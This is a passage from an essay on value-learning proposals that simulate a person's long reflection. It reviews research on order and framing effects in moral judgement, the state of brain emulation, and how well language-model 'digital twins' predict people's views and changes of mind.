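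Most of the change was in judgements of Switch, which went from mildly good to slightly bad. Judgements of Push, in which a man is pushed to his death, hardly changed. A person's values might include some views that shift like those on Switch and others as firm as those on Push. If someone's view of their hundredth birthday is as firm as most people's view of Push, it may matter very little whom they hear first.

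Philosophers were about as susceptible as the other academics. The experiment had a 95% chance of detecting even a small difference between the two groups in how order affected their ratings, and found none. One of several further analyses suggested slightly smaller order effects among philosophers, but this could have been chance. Forty per cent of the philosophers said they had a stable opinion about trolley problems and double effect before the experiment, and a fifth claimed expertise. Neither the philosophers with stable opinions nor the self-described experts were less susceptible than the rest.

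The order of the cases may have swayed professors who specialised in ethics more than other philosophers. Among the ethicists, 26% rated the pair equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% of the other philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman advise caution because they compared many subgroups and the difference between the ethicists and the others was not statistically significant.

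Half the participants, chosen at random, were told to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and imagining other versions of each case and other ways of describing it. Each question appeared after a fifteen-second delay, and they could then take as long as they liked. They spent about twice as long as the other participants on the trolley cases, with a median of 98 seconds on the first and 66 on the second.

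Only 39% of the people told to reflect rated the two cases equally, compared with 54% of the rest, but the order of the cases swayed both groups to the same extent. A minute and a half is too short to test long reflection, but the result does show that reflection can change people's answers without making them less dependent on the order of the cases.

### Lives saved and lives lost

The same participants judged a version of a famous problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In it, an unusual disease will probably kill 800 people. Program A will save 200 of them. Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read the same options described in terms of deaths, with 600 people dying under Program A.

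When the options mentioned deaths, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when the options mentioned people saved. The other academics were again similar, at 83% and 43%. Most of the philosophers knew about framing effects, and the reflection group had just read a request to consider other ways of describing the case, but neither reduced the effect.

Everyone then judged a second disaster with the opposite wording. Their answers were closer to an even split, as we would expect if the first wording still influenced them. This first-mover effect is weaker than the one in Armstrong's example, where the first philosopher makes the second irrelevant.

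The psychologist David Mandel has argued that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. If they do, the sure option is better in the "saved" version, and it is reasonable to choose it more often there. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect in the second case as in the first, and that experts, who presumably knew that the numbers were exact, should have shown a smaller effect. They leave open whether the answers could be rational for some other reason.

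The disease problem is a single example, and it produces an unusually large wording effect. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment compared a positive wording of a moral question with an equivalent negative one, so the analysis covers wording but not order. In experiments where each person saw only one wording, the average effect was $d=0.50$.

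That average is probably too high. Small studies with small effects were missing, and many results only just reached statistical significance, which suggests that journals or researchers had favoured positive findings. McDonald and colleagues used a standard method to estimate the missing results, which added 93 estimated results and lowered the average to 0.22.

If people would otherwise split evenly on a question, an effect of 0.50 means that about 60% agree under one wording and 40% under the other. An effect of 0.22 means roughly 55% and 45%. The corrected effect is modest, but it is enough to reverse the decision of an AI that acts on whichever option has the majority.

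The effect was about the same for students and other adults, and for online and laboratory studies. It was a little smaller where no lives were at stake (0.43 against 0.51), though the difference could be due to chance. More than four-fifths of the results came from the disease problem or close variants of it, and none of the participants were deciding how to live, so the average is weaker evidence about everyday moral questions than the huge sample suggests.

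There is less reason to worry about passing moods and surroundings. In one experiment that Schwitzgebel and Cushman describe, the smell of a cleaning product influenced philosophers about as much as other people, though in a different direction. McDonald and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that found such influences weaker than many psychologists had claimed. The philosopher Joshua Knobe came to a similar view in his 2024 post "Brief Changes to the Situation Don't Have Much Impact on Judgments" on The Experimental Philosophy Blog. These findings make Marcello's tired listener somewhat less worrying, but an experiment that measures a single judgement can't show whether small influences build up over a long chain of reasoning.

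### How many people would have answered differently

Demaree-Cotton thinks that philosophers have drawn too strong a conclusion from these experiments. She argues that a framing effect can be real and still leave most people's judgements unchanged. In her view, we have no reason to call moral intuition unreliable unless framing changes a large share of judgements.

One of Demaree-Cotton's examples is an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron. Nick is selling a Mazda from a year in which a third of the cars had a serious defect. The buyer, Kathy, asks him which year was the bad one, and he lies. Participants judged the lie three times, with Kathy as a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. 88% thought it worse to deceive a friend than a stranger when the stranger came first, compared with 66% when the friend came first. From this difference of 22 percentage points, Demaree-Cotton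 concludes that a participant picked at random had a 78% chance of giving the same answer in the other order.

She did this for every suitable experiment that she knew of. By her method, an average of 80% of judgements would have stayed the same on questions with a statistically significant effect, and the figure for individual questions ranged from 60% to 96%. The average excludes questions on which researchers found no effect, such as whether it is acceptable to push the man off the footbridge. Three of the four least stable results came from a single experiment with only 25 people in each order. She expects everyday moral judgements to be more stable than these because, in studies outside morality, framing effects are weaker when people hold strong attitudes or feel personally involved.

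McDonald and colleagues reject her method. They say it misses many published studies, and that a difference between two groups doesn't show how likely a particular person's judgement is to depend on the frame. For example, 62% of the philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect in one order and 46% in the other. If everyone who was sensitive to order moved in the same direction, 16% of them would have changed their answer. But some may have moved in opposite directions and cancelled out in the totals, so the share who would have changed their answer could be anywhere from 16% to 92%.

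A range that wide sounds silly, but groups of people do sometimes move in opposite directions. Demaree-Cotton's own table includes a case about shooting one captive to save the rest. When the story was about "you", 36% of philosophers thought there was an obligation to shoot, and when it was about "Jim", 9% did. For people without philosophical training the figures were 19% and 53%. If an experimenter had mixed equal numbers from both groups, the totals would have been 27.5% and 31%, and the effect would have nearly vanished. (Demaree-Cotton doubts that this is a framing effect at all, since you know things about yourself that you don't know about Jim. A designer who has to decide whether to ask a simulated person about "you" or about "someone like you" will care about it either way.)

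So her 80% is the most favourable reading of the numbers she collected. It may be close to the truth for some questions, but we can't tell from these experiments, because that would require testing the same person both ways. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four kinds of framing effect, for the same reason, and concluded that their results strengthened the case against the reliability of moral judgement. Even then, a living person may remember their first answer and try to be consistent with it. Giving each version to a fresh copy of a simulated person could avoid this problem, provided that the copies react to order and wording as the person would.

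Demaree-Cotton also raises two difficulties for her own view. Outside the laboratory, a judgement may be subject to several frames at once. If each of five frames independently had a 20% chance of determining it, the chance that at least one did would be

$$1-0.8^5\approx 0.67.$$

She points out that nobody had studied how frames combine, so the real figure might be much lower. She also notes that "20% of judgements" could mean that everybody is sometimes swayed or that a fifth of people are swayed every time, and she suspects the truth is somewhere in between. The second possibility is much more worrying for a procedure that idealises one person, because if that person belongs to the fifth, the average understates how often they are swayed.

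### When the order is a reason

All this assumes that the order of the cases ought to make no difference. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, argue that philosophers have confused two effects. A genuine ordering effect occurs when a person has seen all the same material but ends up with different views depending on the sequence. An updating effect occurs when a person judges a case differently because they have already considered another one. Horne and Livengood don't think an updating effect is, by itself, a reason to distrust the judgement.

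For example, someone who has just thought about Push may have noticed that saving five people by killing one can still be terrible, and then judge Switch with that in mind. Someone who sees Switch first hasn't had that thought yet. Horne and Livengood argue that if we condemned every judgement that depended on what came before, we would also have to condemn memory, perception, testimony and careful reasoning.

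This seems right about most of the trolley results, where people rated each case as it came up. The philosopher Sam Rickless, one of Schwitzgebel's readers, suggested that seeing Switch first may draw attention to how the bystander only diverts an existing danger, while seeing Push first may draw attention to the bystander acting at all. Horne and Livengood mention vividness as another possible explanation, without endorsing it. On either explanation, the earlier case changes what people notice in the later one, and reflection is partly meant to help people notice things.

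Learning from earlier cases is a weaker explanation for the order effect on principles. The philosophers who differed over double effect had all seen the same cases when they answered, so they had no more cases to learn from. If the result is real, it is the kind of effect that Horne and Livengood agree is suspicious, though they think the evidence for such effects is weak, and the failed replication supports them. The order effect that everyone can reproduce therefore has an innocent explanation, while the effect on principles, which would seriously trouble a designer, has appeared clearly only once.

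Some evidence comes from outside ethics. The psychologists Dennis and Ahn showed people trials in which somebody did or did not eat a plant and did or did not have an allergic reaction. One block of trials mostly suggested that the plant caused the reaction, and another mostly suggested that the plant prevented it. Everyone saw the same trials, but people who first saw the block suggesting that the plant caused the reaction gave it a higher final rating as a cause. Question order also affects people's answers to counterfactual questions, a category that includes "What would I want if I had met Kurtz first?" *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning* compares several computer models of such answers and finds that the model that best matches people also produces systematic order effects.

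Even an ideal reasoner can be sensitive to order under one well-known rule, which Horne and Livengood also discuss. If an experience changes how confident you are in some claim $e$ without making you certain, Jeffrey's rule gives your new confidence in another claim $p$ as

$$P_{\text{new}}(p)=P(p\mid e)\,P_{\text{new}}(e)+P(p\mid \neg e)\,P_{\text{new}}(\neg e).$$

Suppose $e$ is "I would be healthy at a hundred and ten" and $p$ is "I should want to live past a hundred". The person is 90% confident of $p$ if $e$ is true, and 10% confident if it is false. Talking to a cheerful doctor leaves them 80% confident of $e$, and talking to a gloomy one leaves them 30% confident. If they talk to the cheerful doctor last, their confidence in $p$ is $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$. If they talk to the gloomy one last, it is 0.34.

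A defender of the rule can answer that the evidence differs between the two orders. A doctor who takes you from 30% to 80% must have given you stronger evidence than one who takes you from 70% to 80%. But this reply works only if we can say what counts as one piece of evidence. Horne and Livengood give the example of a child who sees her mother laugh and then scowl, and ask whether she has seen two things or a single change. They have no answer, and think that anyone who says order should never matter needs one. The designers face a similar problem when they have to decide whether three versions of Kurtz's case are one argument or three.

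### What one argument can do

In most of these experiments, participants read a case and answer a question, and nobody argues with them. To learn how philosophers like Long and Kurtz might affect people's answers, we would want to see how people respond to an argument against something they believe, and whether its effect wears off.

Horne and Livengood describe an experiment of this sort that Horne ran with other colleagues. Participants first rated many controversial claims, including a utilitarian principle, which they strongly endorsed. Later they considered the Transplant dilemma, in which a surgeon could kill one healthy person and use the organs to save several patients. The great majority judged that the surgeon shouldn't, which contradicts the principle. When they rated the principle again, they agreed with it less, and the change lasted several hours.

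The researchers hid the dilemma among many others, half of them related to other beliefs on the list, and labelled only the ends of the scale. This would have made it hard for people to remember an earlier rating, such as 73 out of 100, and simply adjust it. One counterexample can therefore change a general moral belief for the rest of an afternoon, even when nobody argues for the change. The researchers didn't test whether the belief could be changed back. A defence of utilitarianism might have restored it completely, in which case Long's advantage from speaking first would last only until Kurtz spoke.

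Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, tested how advice affects people's judgements about sacrificing one life to save five. ChatGPT had given conflicting advice on this dilemma, so some participants read advice in favour of the sacrifice and others read advice against it. Their judgements moved towards the advice they had read, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them. An AI therefore shouldn't put much trust in a simulated person's answer to "Did Professor Long sway you, or would you have thought so anyway?" Each participant read advice on only one side, so the experiment didn't test whether the opposite advice would have undone the effect.

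AI advisers have also become more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) report, as their title puts it, that *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. If an AI plays the philosopher, its arguments may therefore move the simulated person more than a human's would. That makes the choice of speaker more important, but it doesn't show that the first speaker wins. If Long and Kurtz are equally persuasive AIs, whoever speaks second benefits from the extra skill too.

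To test Armstrong's assumption of permanent lock-in, researchers would give half their participants Long's argument and then Kurtz's, and the other half the reverse. They would ask for a verdict only after participants had heard both, and again months later. Only a difference between the groups that lasted for months would support the assumption. The 2012 question about double effect comes closest to this design, but it followed cases rather than speeches and wasn't repeated months later.

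### Hearing both sides

Many procedures rely on balanced arguments to protect people from undue influence. If people hear the best arguments on each side and have time to think about them, it may no longer matter which side went first. The reflection group in the 2015 experiment is a weak test of this, because its members had to supply the arguments themselves.

There is only a little evidence on how people respond to reasons. In psychological experiments on moral change, people who read reasons and evidence sometimes revised their views, mainly because they relied less on their first intuition. Deliberation was associated with greater confidence but not with a change of view. If this holds more widely, a simulated person who has thought for a long time and feels very sure may only have grown more attached to their original view. Designers would do better to check whether separate runs agree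 than how confident the simulated person is in each run.

Aaron Maltais, a reader of Schwitzgebel's post, proposed an experiment much like showing a simulated person both outcomes. Experimenters would tell the philosophers that the order of the cases tends to affect people's judgements and the reasons they give, then let them reconsider. If the philosophers changed their answers, Maltais thought, the problem might only have been missing information, which needn't be deeply troubling. The problem would look worse if they assumed that the bias affected only other people, or if they tried to escape it and couldn't.

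Schwitzgebel didn't know whether the information would weaken the order effect or strengthen it. It could strengthen the effect by making people keener to be consistent, since he and Cushman suspected that the wish for consistency was part of the cause. Someone who had already condemned pushing the man might then condemn flipping the switch even more firmly, to be consistent. He added that philosophers might settle on the wrong answers, so stable answers wouldn't prove much.

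In the 2015 experiment, 62 per cent of the philosophers already knew about framing effects, and they were no less subject to them than the others. This is only a partial answer, because knowing that people in general are biased is different from seeing your own two answers side by side, which would take a simulation.

### Minutes and decades

All of these experiments involve far less reflection than the proposals call for. The participants read a handful of short cases in quick succession, and most answered within a minute or two. Horne and Livengood cite an older review by Hogarth and Einhorn, which explains why longer material tends to weaken order effects. Someone who spends a week on each argument might therefore be less affected by the order. But someone who reflects for a century has many more chances to build on an early accident, and a questionnaire can't detect that.

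The closest thing to a long-run case comes from the history of philosophy. In a variant of Switch called Loop, the side track curves back to the main line, so the one person's body stops the boxcar from reaching the five. Many moral philosophers think it is still permissible to divert the boxcar. Michael Otsuka, in a 2008 article that he quotes under Schwitzgebel's post, wonders whether they think so only because Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced Loop alongside the ordinary trolley case. He suggests that if philosophers had first encountered a looping case alongside one like Push, they might have had the opposite intuition, and the debate could have gone very differently.

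He tried this on a lecture class, showing the students a case like Push and then a looping version of it before they had heard of the ordinary trolley case. By a show of hands, most of those willing to give an opinion thought it wrong to kill the one person in either case. The students hadn't argued with experts or spent years thinking about the cases, so we can't tell whether they would have kept that view. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also took a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem, to see whether the order in which an author presents the cases correlates with the view the author defends. They found no strong relationship, though Schwitzgebel thought the question deserved a more systematic search.

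## How faithful the simulation must be, and how faithful simulations are now

Designers can apply what they learn from a simulated person to the real person only if the simulation reacts as that person would. How closely the two must match depends on how reflection works, especially on whether people recover from early mistakes.

### Copying a brain or predicting its answers

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses *emulation* only for a model that produces a brain's outputs by reproducing the causes inside it, down to some chosen level of detail. A *simulation*, in the report's narrower sense, only has to give the same outputs for the same inputs. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if you ask about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it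 will probably make one up. An emulation of the writer would either have the memory or report that it had none.

A question about considered values is like a question about the missing memory. The diary may record that its author dreads old age, but not what they would think after a year of arguing with Long and Kurtz. An emulation could go through that year, whereas a language model has to predict the outcome from information about the author and about people in general.

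In some proposals, such as Christiano's 2012 scheme, the AI never runs the simulated person and only has to estimate the verdict they would reach. It can do this without following each step if the person's reflection would lead to the same verdict from a range of starting points. But if small differences in the starting point would change the verdict, the AI needs to know that starting point precisely.

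### How small errors build up

Suppose a simulation follows the person's reflection step by step, and at each step has a probability $p$ of reacting differently from the real person. If the errors are independent, the chance that it hasn't diverged after $n$ steps is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of getting through 100 steps without an error is about 37%, and the chance of getting through 500 is about 0.7%. A 90% chance of getting through 10,000 steps would require an error rate of at most about one in 95,000. If a step is one reaction to one paragraph, reading a few long books would take 10,000 steps.

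But a simulation can diverge from the person and still end up with the same values. Let $g_t$ be the gap between the simulation's view and the person's after $t$ steps, $r$ the share of the gap that survives each step, and $e_t$ any new error:

$$g_{t+1}=r\,g_t+e_t.$$

Suppose that 1% of steps add a new error of one unit, in a random direction. If reflection removes a tenth of any gap at each step ($r=0.9$), the typical gap levels off at about 0.23 units. If errors neither fade nor grow ($r=1$), the typical gap is 2.2 units after 500 steps and 10 after 10,000. If each gap grows by 1% a step ($r=1.01$), the typical gap is about 100 units after 500 steps.

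When $r=0.9$, reflection converges, so a fairly crude simulation is good enough. Marcello had the growing gap in mind when he worried that a passing mood could influence which arguments someone later trusts. If he is right about how people reflect, hardly any simulation would be good enough for a long procedure.

In Armstrong's example, the first philosopher someone meets permanently settles the verdict, so a simulation that predicts that meeting correctly 99% of the time will also get the verdict right 99% of the time, even if it handles everything afterwards badly. It is harder to simulate someone whose many small choices, such as which books to read and which friends to keep, each partly lock in the verdict.

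Random errors also partly cancel out, but errors in the same direction don't. A steady push of 0.01 units per step eventually leaves the simulation 0.1 units off for good when $r=0.9$, and 5 units off after 500 steps when $r=1$. Every copy would have the same bias, so a thousand runs could agree closely and all be wrong about the person.

What counts as an error is also not obvious, because the person might react differently on different days. If someone would side with Long on six days out of ten, a faithful simulation should do so in six runs out of ten, and one that always did would be too consistent. Similarly, one forum commenter argued that if a plan relies on an AI to predict very long deliberation, exact predictions may be infeasible, and it is hard to specify which approximate ones are valid.

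### An unfamiliar place to think

Even a perfect copy of someone's brain could give a misleading answer if it has to think in conditions the person would never face. A reader of Christiano's 2012 scheme asked him to imagine being kidnapped, put in a box and told to spend the rest of his life answering an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure someone of cancer. He might grow resentful, become mentally ill after ten years, and give the wrong answer out of spite. A simulation started from a snapshot of his brain would feel the same way, so a more faithful simulation wouldn't help in this case.

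The obvious remedies for the simulated person's boredom and resentment have their own problems. Designers can't simply cut out whatever parts of the brain produce these feelings. Entertainment might distract the person from the question or change their values. If the simulation ends as soon as the person answers, they may spend their time thinking about their approaching death.

Christiano replied that the unlimited computer would let the person make their surroundings pleasant. The reader then worried that someone who controls everything around them could start with an attractive companion, move on to stimulating their own pleasure directly, and put off the question for ever. The reader also worried that designing a whole environment might change the person's character, as an untested psychedelic drug could. Another reader thought the job was far too hard for one person, who would have to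 organise a society of emulated people while keeping everyone's values, including their own, from drifting.

Christiano pointed out another way the person's values could change. Somebody who wakes up with an apparently infinite computer will soon realise that their situation is hypothetical. He wrote that discovering this about himself would change his views about the moral relevance of hypothetical people. One could call this change insight, since the person has learned what it is like to be one of these people, or self-interest, since they now have a stake in the answer.

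The hundredth birthday shows that ordinary features of the simulation could matter too. A simulated person who has spent three hundred comfortable years reflecting may decide that Long was wrong, because they have already lived past a hundred and it went well. But the living person would reach a hundred in an ageing body. Designers could hide the passing years from the simulated person, but that would deceive the person whose judgement they want to trust. A procedure that takes a single day, like QACI's, mostly avoids this problem.

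If simulated people can suffer, the designers also have duties to them. Spite after ten years in a box would then be a sign that the designers had mistreated somebody, and each of a thousand reruns would repeat the mistreatment. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) mention in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that researchers like using language models as subjects partly because they can put them through harmful scenarios without ethical risk. That claim would be much harder to make about an emulation that reproduced the causes of a person's distress, although philosophers disagree about whether such an emulation would feel anything.

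### How far brain emulation has got

To emulate a brain, researchers have to record its activity, map its structure and build a working model from both. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as of September 2025 nobody had simultaneously recorded the individual activity of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. The best recordings covered about half the neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* and about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain. They lasted minutes or hours and were usually too slow to catch individual signals.

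Brain mapping has gone further. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to show the connections between neurons is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain. Human proofreaders had fully checked 104 neurons among its roughly 16,000 identified cells. Images of a whole human brain would take up at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

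The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first *C. elegans* map to around $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Even at $100 each, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost more than $8 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

Models of the worm *C. elegans* reproduce particular behaviours in a simulated body, and models of the fruit fly's brain predict how its feeding and grooming circuits respond. Engineers have also run networks roughly the size of a human brain on large computers to test whether the hardware could run them. These networks use simplified neurons and don't copy any individual's brain.

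Two difficulties matter particularly for finding someone's values. Years of reflection change a person, so an emulation has to reproduce accurately how connections between neurons grow, strengthen and disappear. Recordings that last a few hours can't show whether it does. Mapping also requires technicians to preserve the brain after death and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, so there is no living person to compare the emulation with. Researchers would have to record many of the person's reactions before death and set some aside to test the emulation.

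Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They suggest studying small animals to learn how a brain's structure determines its activity, and then inferring the activity of larger brains from their structure. They note that nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

### Language models of particular people

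Language models can already produce answers on behalf of a named person. In an early test, Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, extra training on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions, then mixed each of his answers with four of the model's. Experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer 51% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing, so the model's answers could often pass for his. But the experiment didn't test whether the same objections would change both Dennett's answers and the model's.

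In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built agents from two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people. Peng and colleagues report that these agents reached a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that Park's team divided each agent's accuracy by how accurately the participant repeated their own answers two weeks later. If somebody repeats 80% of their answers, an agent with a relative accuracy of 85% gets 68% right.

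This is a fair way to allow for people's inconsistency, but the data aren't public. Peng and colleagues say it is therefore hard to tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. The overlap matters because if you explained your view of gun laws in the interview, an agent that predicts that view is mostly demonstrating recall.

Another team then released Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans who each answered over 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. A *digital twin* is a language model that is given one person's answers and asked to respond as that person would. On questions the researchers had held back, twins scored about 0.72. That is 0.88 times what people scored when their own earlier answers served as the prediction, which implies that people scored only about 0.82.

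Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics ranging from privacy to political donations, and asked their simulated twins the same questions. They also tested the model with less information about each person.

| What the model had to go on | Average accuracy | Average correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and answers chosen at random | 0.629 | 0.00 |
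| The question alone | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age and political party | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| The person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Random answers do so well because the accuracy score gives partial credit. On a seven-point scale, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.833. Twins given over 500 of a person's answers scored 0.014 higher than twins given only the question, and did not score significantly higher than twins given 14 demographic facts.

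The correlation measures how well the twins rank people on each question, and the extra answers did improve it. But a correlation of 0.20 means the twins account for only about 4% of the variation between people.

Changing the model made little difference. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and several others, and their best version reached an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.23. Centaur, a model trained specifically to predict human behaviour, did worse in their tests than the general-purpose GPT-4.1. A summary a tenth as long as the full set of answers worked about as well, so more questionnaire data of the same kind may not help much.

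### Where the twins go wrong

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were also closer to those of the model given no personal information than to those of the person it was supposed to copy. Peng and colleagues compare this to giving too much weight to a prior belief and too little to the evidence.

Correlations were lower on political questions and on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable. Many questions about values fit one or both descriptions. Accuracy was higher for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. A devout, poor or politically unusual person would therefore have more reason to distrust a twin's account of their values.

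The errors also tended to be in the same direction, so they wouldn't cancel out over a long simulation. Twins were more trusting of other people than their human counterparts, more willing to pay taxes for everybody's healthcare, and more comfortable with algorithms in hiring. When a job advert mentioned a hiring algorithm, people rated the firm's hiring policies 0.30 points less fair and unbiased on average, while the twins rated them about 0.04 points lower.

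One of the 19 studies asked people which news stories they would share. People rated the source as important, yet showed no significant preference for trustworthy sources when they rated actual articles. Their twins did prefer trustworthy sources, with about 69% favouring them, compared with 46% of people.

Such a twin behaves more as the person thinks they should, but the improvement comes from the language model and not from anything in the person. It is therefore a poor reason to regard the twin as partly idealised. The same model would make a twin more careful about sources even if its owner decided, on reflection, that sharing silly headlines with friends was worthwhile.

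### Wording and order in language models

A faithful simulation should be exactly as sensitive to wording and order as the person is. Language models are sensitive to wording. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, described risky choices to six models in terms of either gains or losses. When the models had no further information to read, each chose the safe option less often under the loss wording, by between 27 and 79 percentage points.

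Whether that is more than people depends on which people are compared. The same study included 198 students, who could read extra information before deciding. Their decisions differed by 19 points when they had read little or nothing, and showed no clear difference when they had read more. But they always saw the gain scenarios first, so order may have contributed. They also chose how much to read, so the study can't show that reading more made them less sensitive to wording. The philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's disease problem showed a difference of 47 points, well within the models' range. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) concludes that it is unsettled whether wording and order affect models more than people.

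The largest comparison covers 82 models but no people. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) describes a voting problem in which individual and group interests conflict, in two logically equivalent versions. The models chose one of the options 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% in the other, and some families of models were much more sensitive to the framing than others. If a designer builds a simulated person on one model and checks it on another, a disagreement may come from the models rather than the person.

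Models can also respond alike to cases that people judge differently. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), models gave moral ratings much like people's on 30 familiar scenarios. The study then changed a few words in the scenarios to alter their meaning. People rated campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning for wrongfully convicted ones, but the models mostly rated the two campaigns the same. A simulated person with this weakness might not notice the step on which Long's argument depends.

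Famous experiments are a poor test of a simulation's faithfulness, because the models' training data probably includes descriptions of them. Peng and colleagues tested for the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. The twins showed it strongly in a well-known experiment but not in a new one. They also failed to show the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. So a twin that gives typically human answers to the trolley problem may only be reproducing its training data, and those answers are weak evidence of how it would respond to an unpublished argument.

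Models tend to favour an option because of its position in the prompt, so *Do large language models rank moral values?* presents every pair of moral violations in both orders. That is sensible for studying a model, but a designer who averages over both orders to remove the model's bias from a simulation will also remove any order effect that belongs to the person being simulated. To separate the two, the designer would have to know how strongly order affects that person, which is hard to measure because a living person asked in both orders may remember their first answer.

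Making models insensitive to context wouldn't solve this, because people's moral judgments also depend on context. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) includes a survey on ambiguous moral dilemmas in which 57% of people's answers favoured breaking a rule. Three changes to the context each made people significantly more willing to break it.

Instructing models to apply a moral theory also changes their answers. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tested 14 models on 27 trolley problems under ten instructions, including one to reason as a utilitarian. That instruction produced the highest rate of intervention, 82%. It also produced the largest departure from human consensus, partly because the models gave justifications that few people would accept, such as approving of bribery. The models were following the instruction, which doesn't show that utilitarianism persuaded them.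 Similarly, a simulated person might side with Long because the prompt contained his view and the model used it as a cue.

### Predicting a change of mind

Most of the proposals require predicting how a person would respond to arguments, which is a different skill from predicting the person's present opinions. Some recent studies have examined changes of mind directly.

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 language models with 341 people who had rated statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, seen other people's ratings and then had a chance to revise their own. The models received each person's demographic details and personality scores and went through the same stages. Their changes of view correlated only weakly with those of the people they were simulating, and 11 of the 12 followed the other participants' ratings more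 closely than people did. Larger models weren't consistently better.

These twins were built from far less data than Peng's, and all the models were openly available ones the researchers could run themselves, so better simulations are possible. Each person had completed three rounds, which Proma and colleagues simulated separately, partly so that a mistake in one wouldn't carry over to the next. A simulation of years of reflection would have to build each conversation on the earlier ones, so mistakes could carry over.

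ChangeMyView is an online forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and publicly credit any reply that changes their view. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies from it. One reply in each pair had changed the poster's mind and the other hadn't. Eight models played the poster, read one reply at a time and judged whether it had changed their view. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

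Individual models erred in different directions. GLM-4.7 rejected about 62% of the replies that had persuaded the poster, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 75% of those that had not. Yet the models' judgments matched one another much more than they matched people's. People were more likely to change their minds when a reply used vocabulary that wasn't in the original post, whereas models were more likely to accept replies that stayed close to the post's vocabulary. Models also gave too little weight to appeals to emotion and too much to signs of credibility. Agreement among several models is therefore weak evidence that they are right about what would persuade somebody.

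Every model became harder to persuade when the researchers asked it to predict the poster's reaction instead of playing the poster. A designer who asks "What do you think now?" may therefore get a different verdict from one who asks "What would this person think now?", and neither wording is obviously right.

If errors were independent, a model that is right 59% of the time would have about a 0.5% chance of getting ten reactions in a row right. This calculation is harsh because half the replies in the test had succeeded, whereas most arguments in ordinary life fail, so a simulation that always predicted no change of mind would look fairly accurate there. The models also had no information about the poster except the post. And some of the replies may have failed only because the poster had already read a similar one, but the models judged each reply without seeing the others.

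A conversation gives a fuller picture than a single reply. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 try to talk people out of their opinions, and asked participants to rate their agreement after each message. About half barely moved. Most of the others moved a lot early on, then drifted partly back before the conversation ended. This counts a little against Armstrong's assumption that the effect of a first conversation lasts for ever, though nobody in the study argued the other side.

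Moore and colleagues found that language models playing the participants didn't reproduce these patterns, so they built a simulated listener with explicit beliefs. For a claim such as "social media are making people stupid", the listener has a small network of related beliefs, for example about attention spans. A language model splits each message into points, and each point nudges the related beliefs up or down. The model then writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs. This seems a promising way to prevent a simulated person from agreeing with whatever it heard last.

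Another language model rated how human each conversation looked, out of 100. The new listener scored 81, real people 80 and an ordinary language model about 65. But a high score doesn't show that the listener resembles any particular person. Moore and colleagues also designed a test that compares each simulator with real people who began with similar beliefs. That is closer to what the proposals need, but two people who start with similar beliefs may still be persuaded by different arguments.

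Another of the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues is the closest thing to a test on individuals with plenty of data. They asked 1,001 people and their twins to rate a universal basic income on a scale from 0 to 100. Everyone then had to write a compelling argument for the other side and rate the policy again. On average, people moved 6.17 points towards the other side, and the twins moved only 2.80. Peng and colleagues had wondered whether the twins would instead give up their views too easily, because developers train language models to be obedient.

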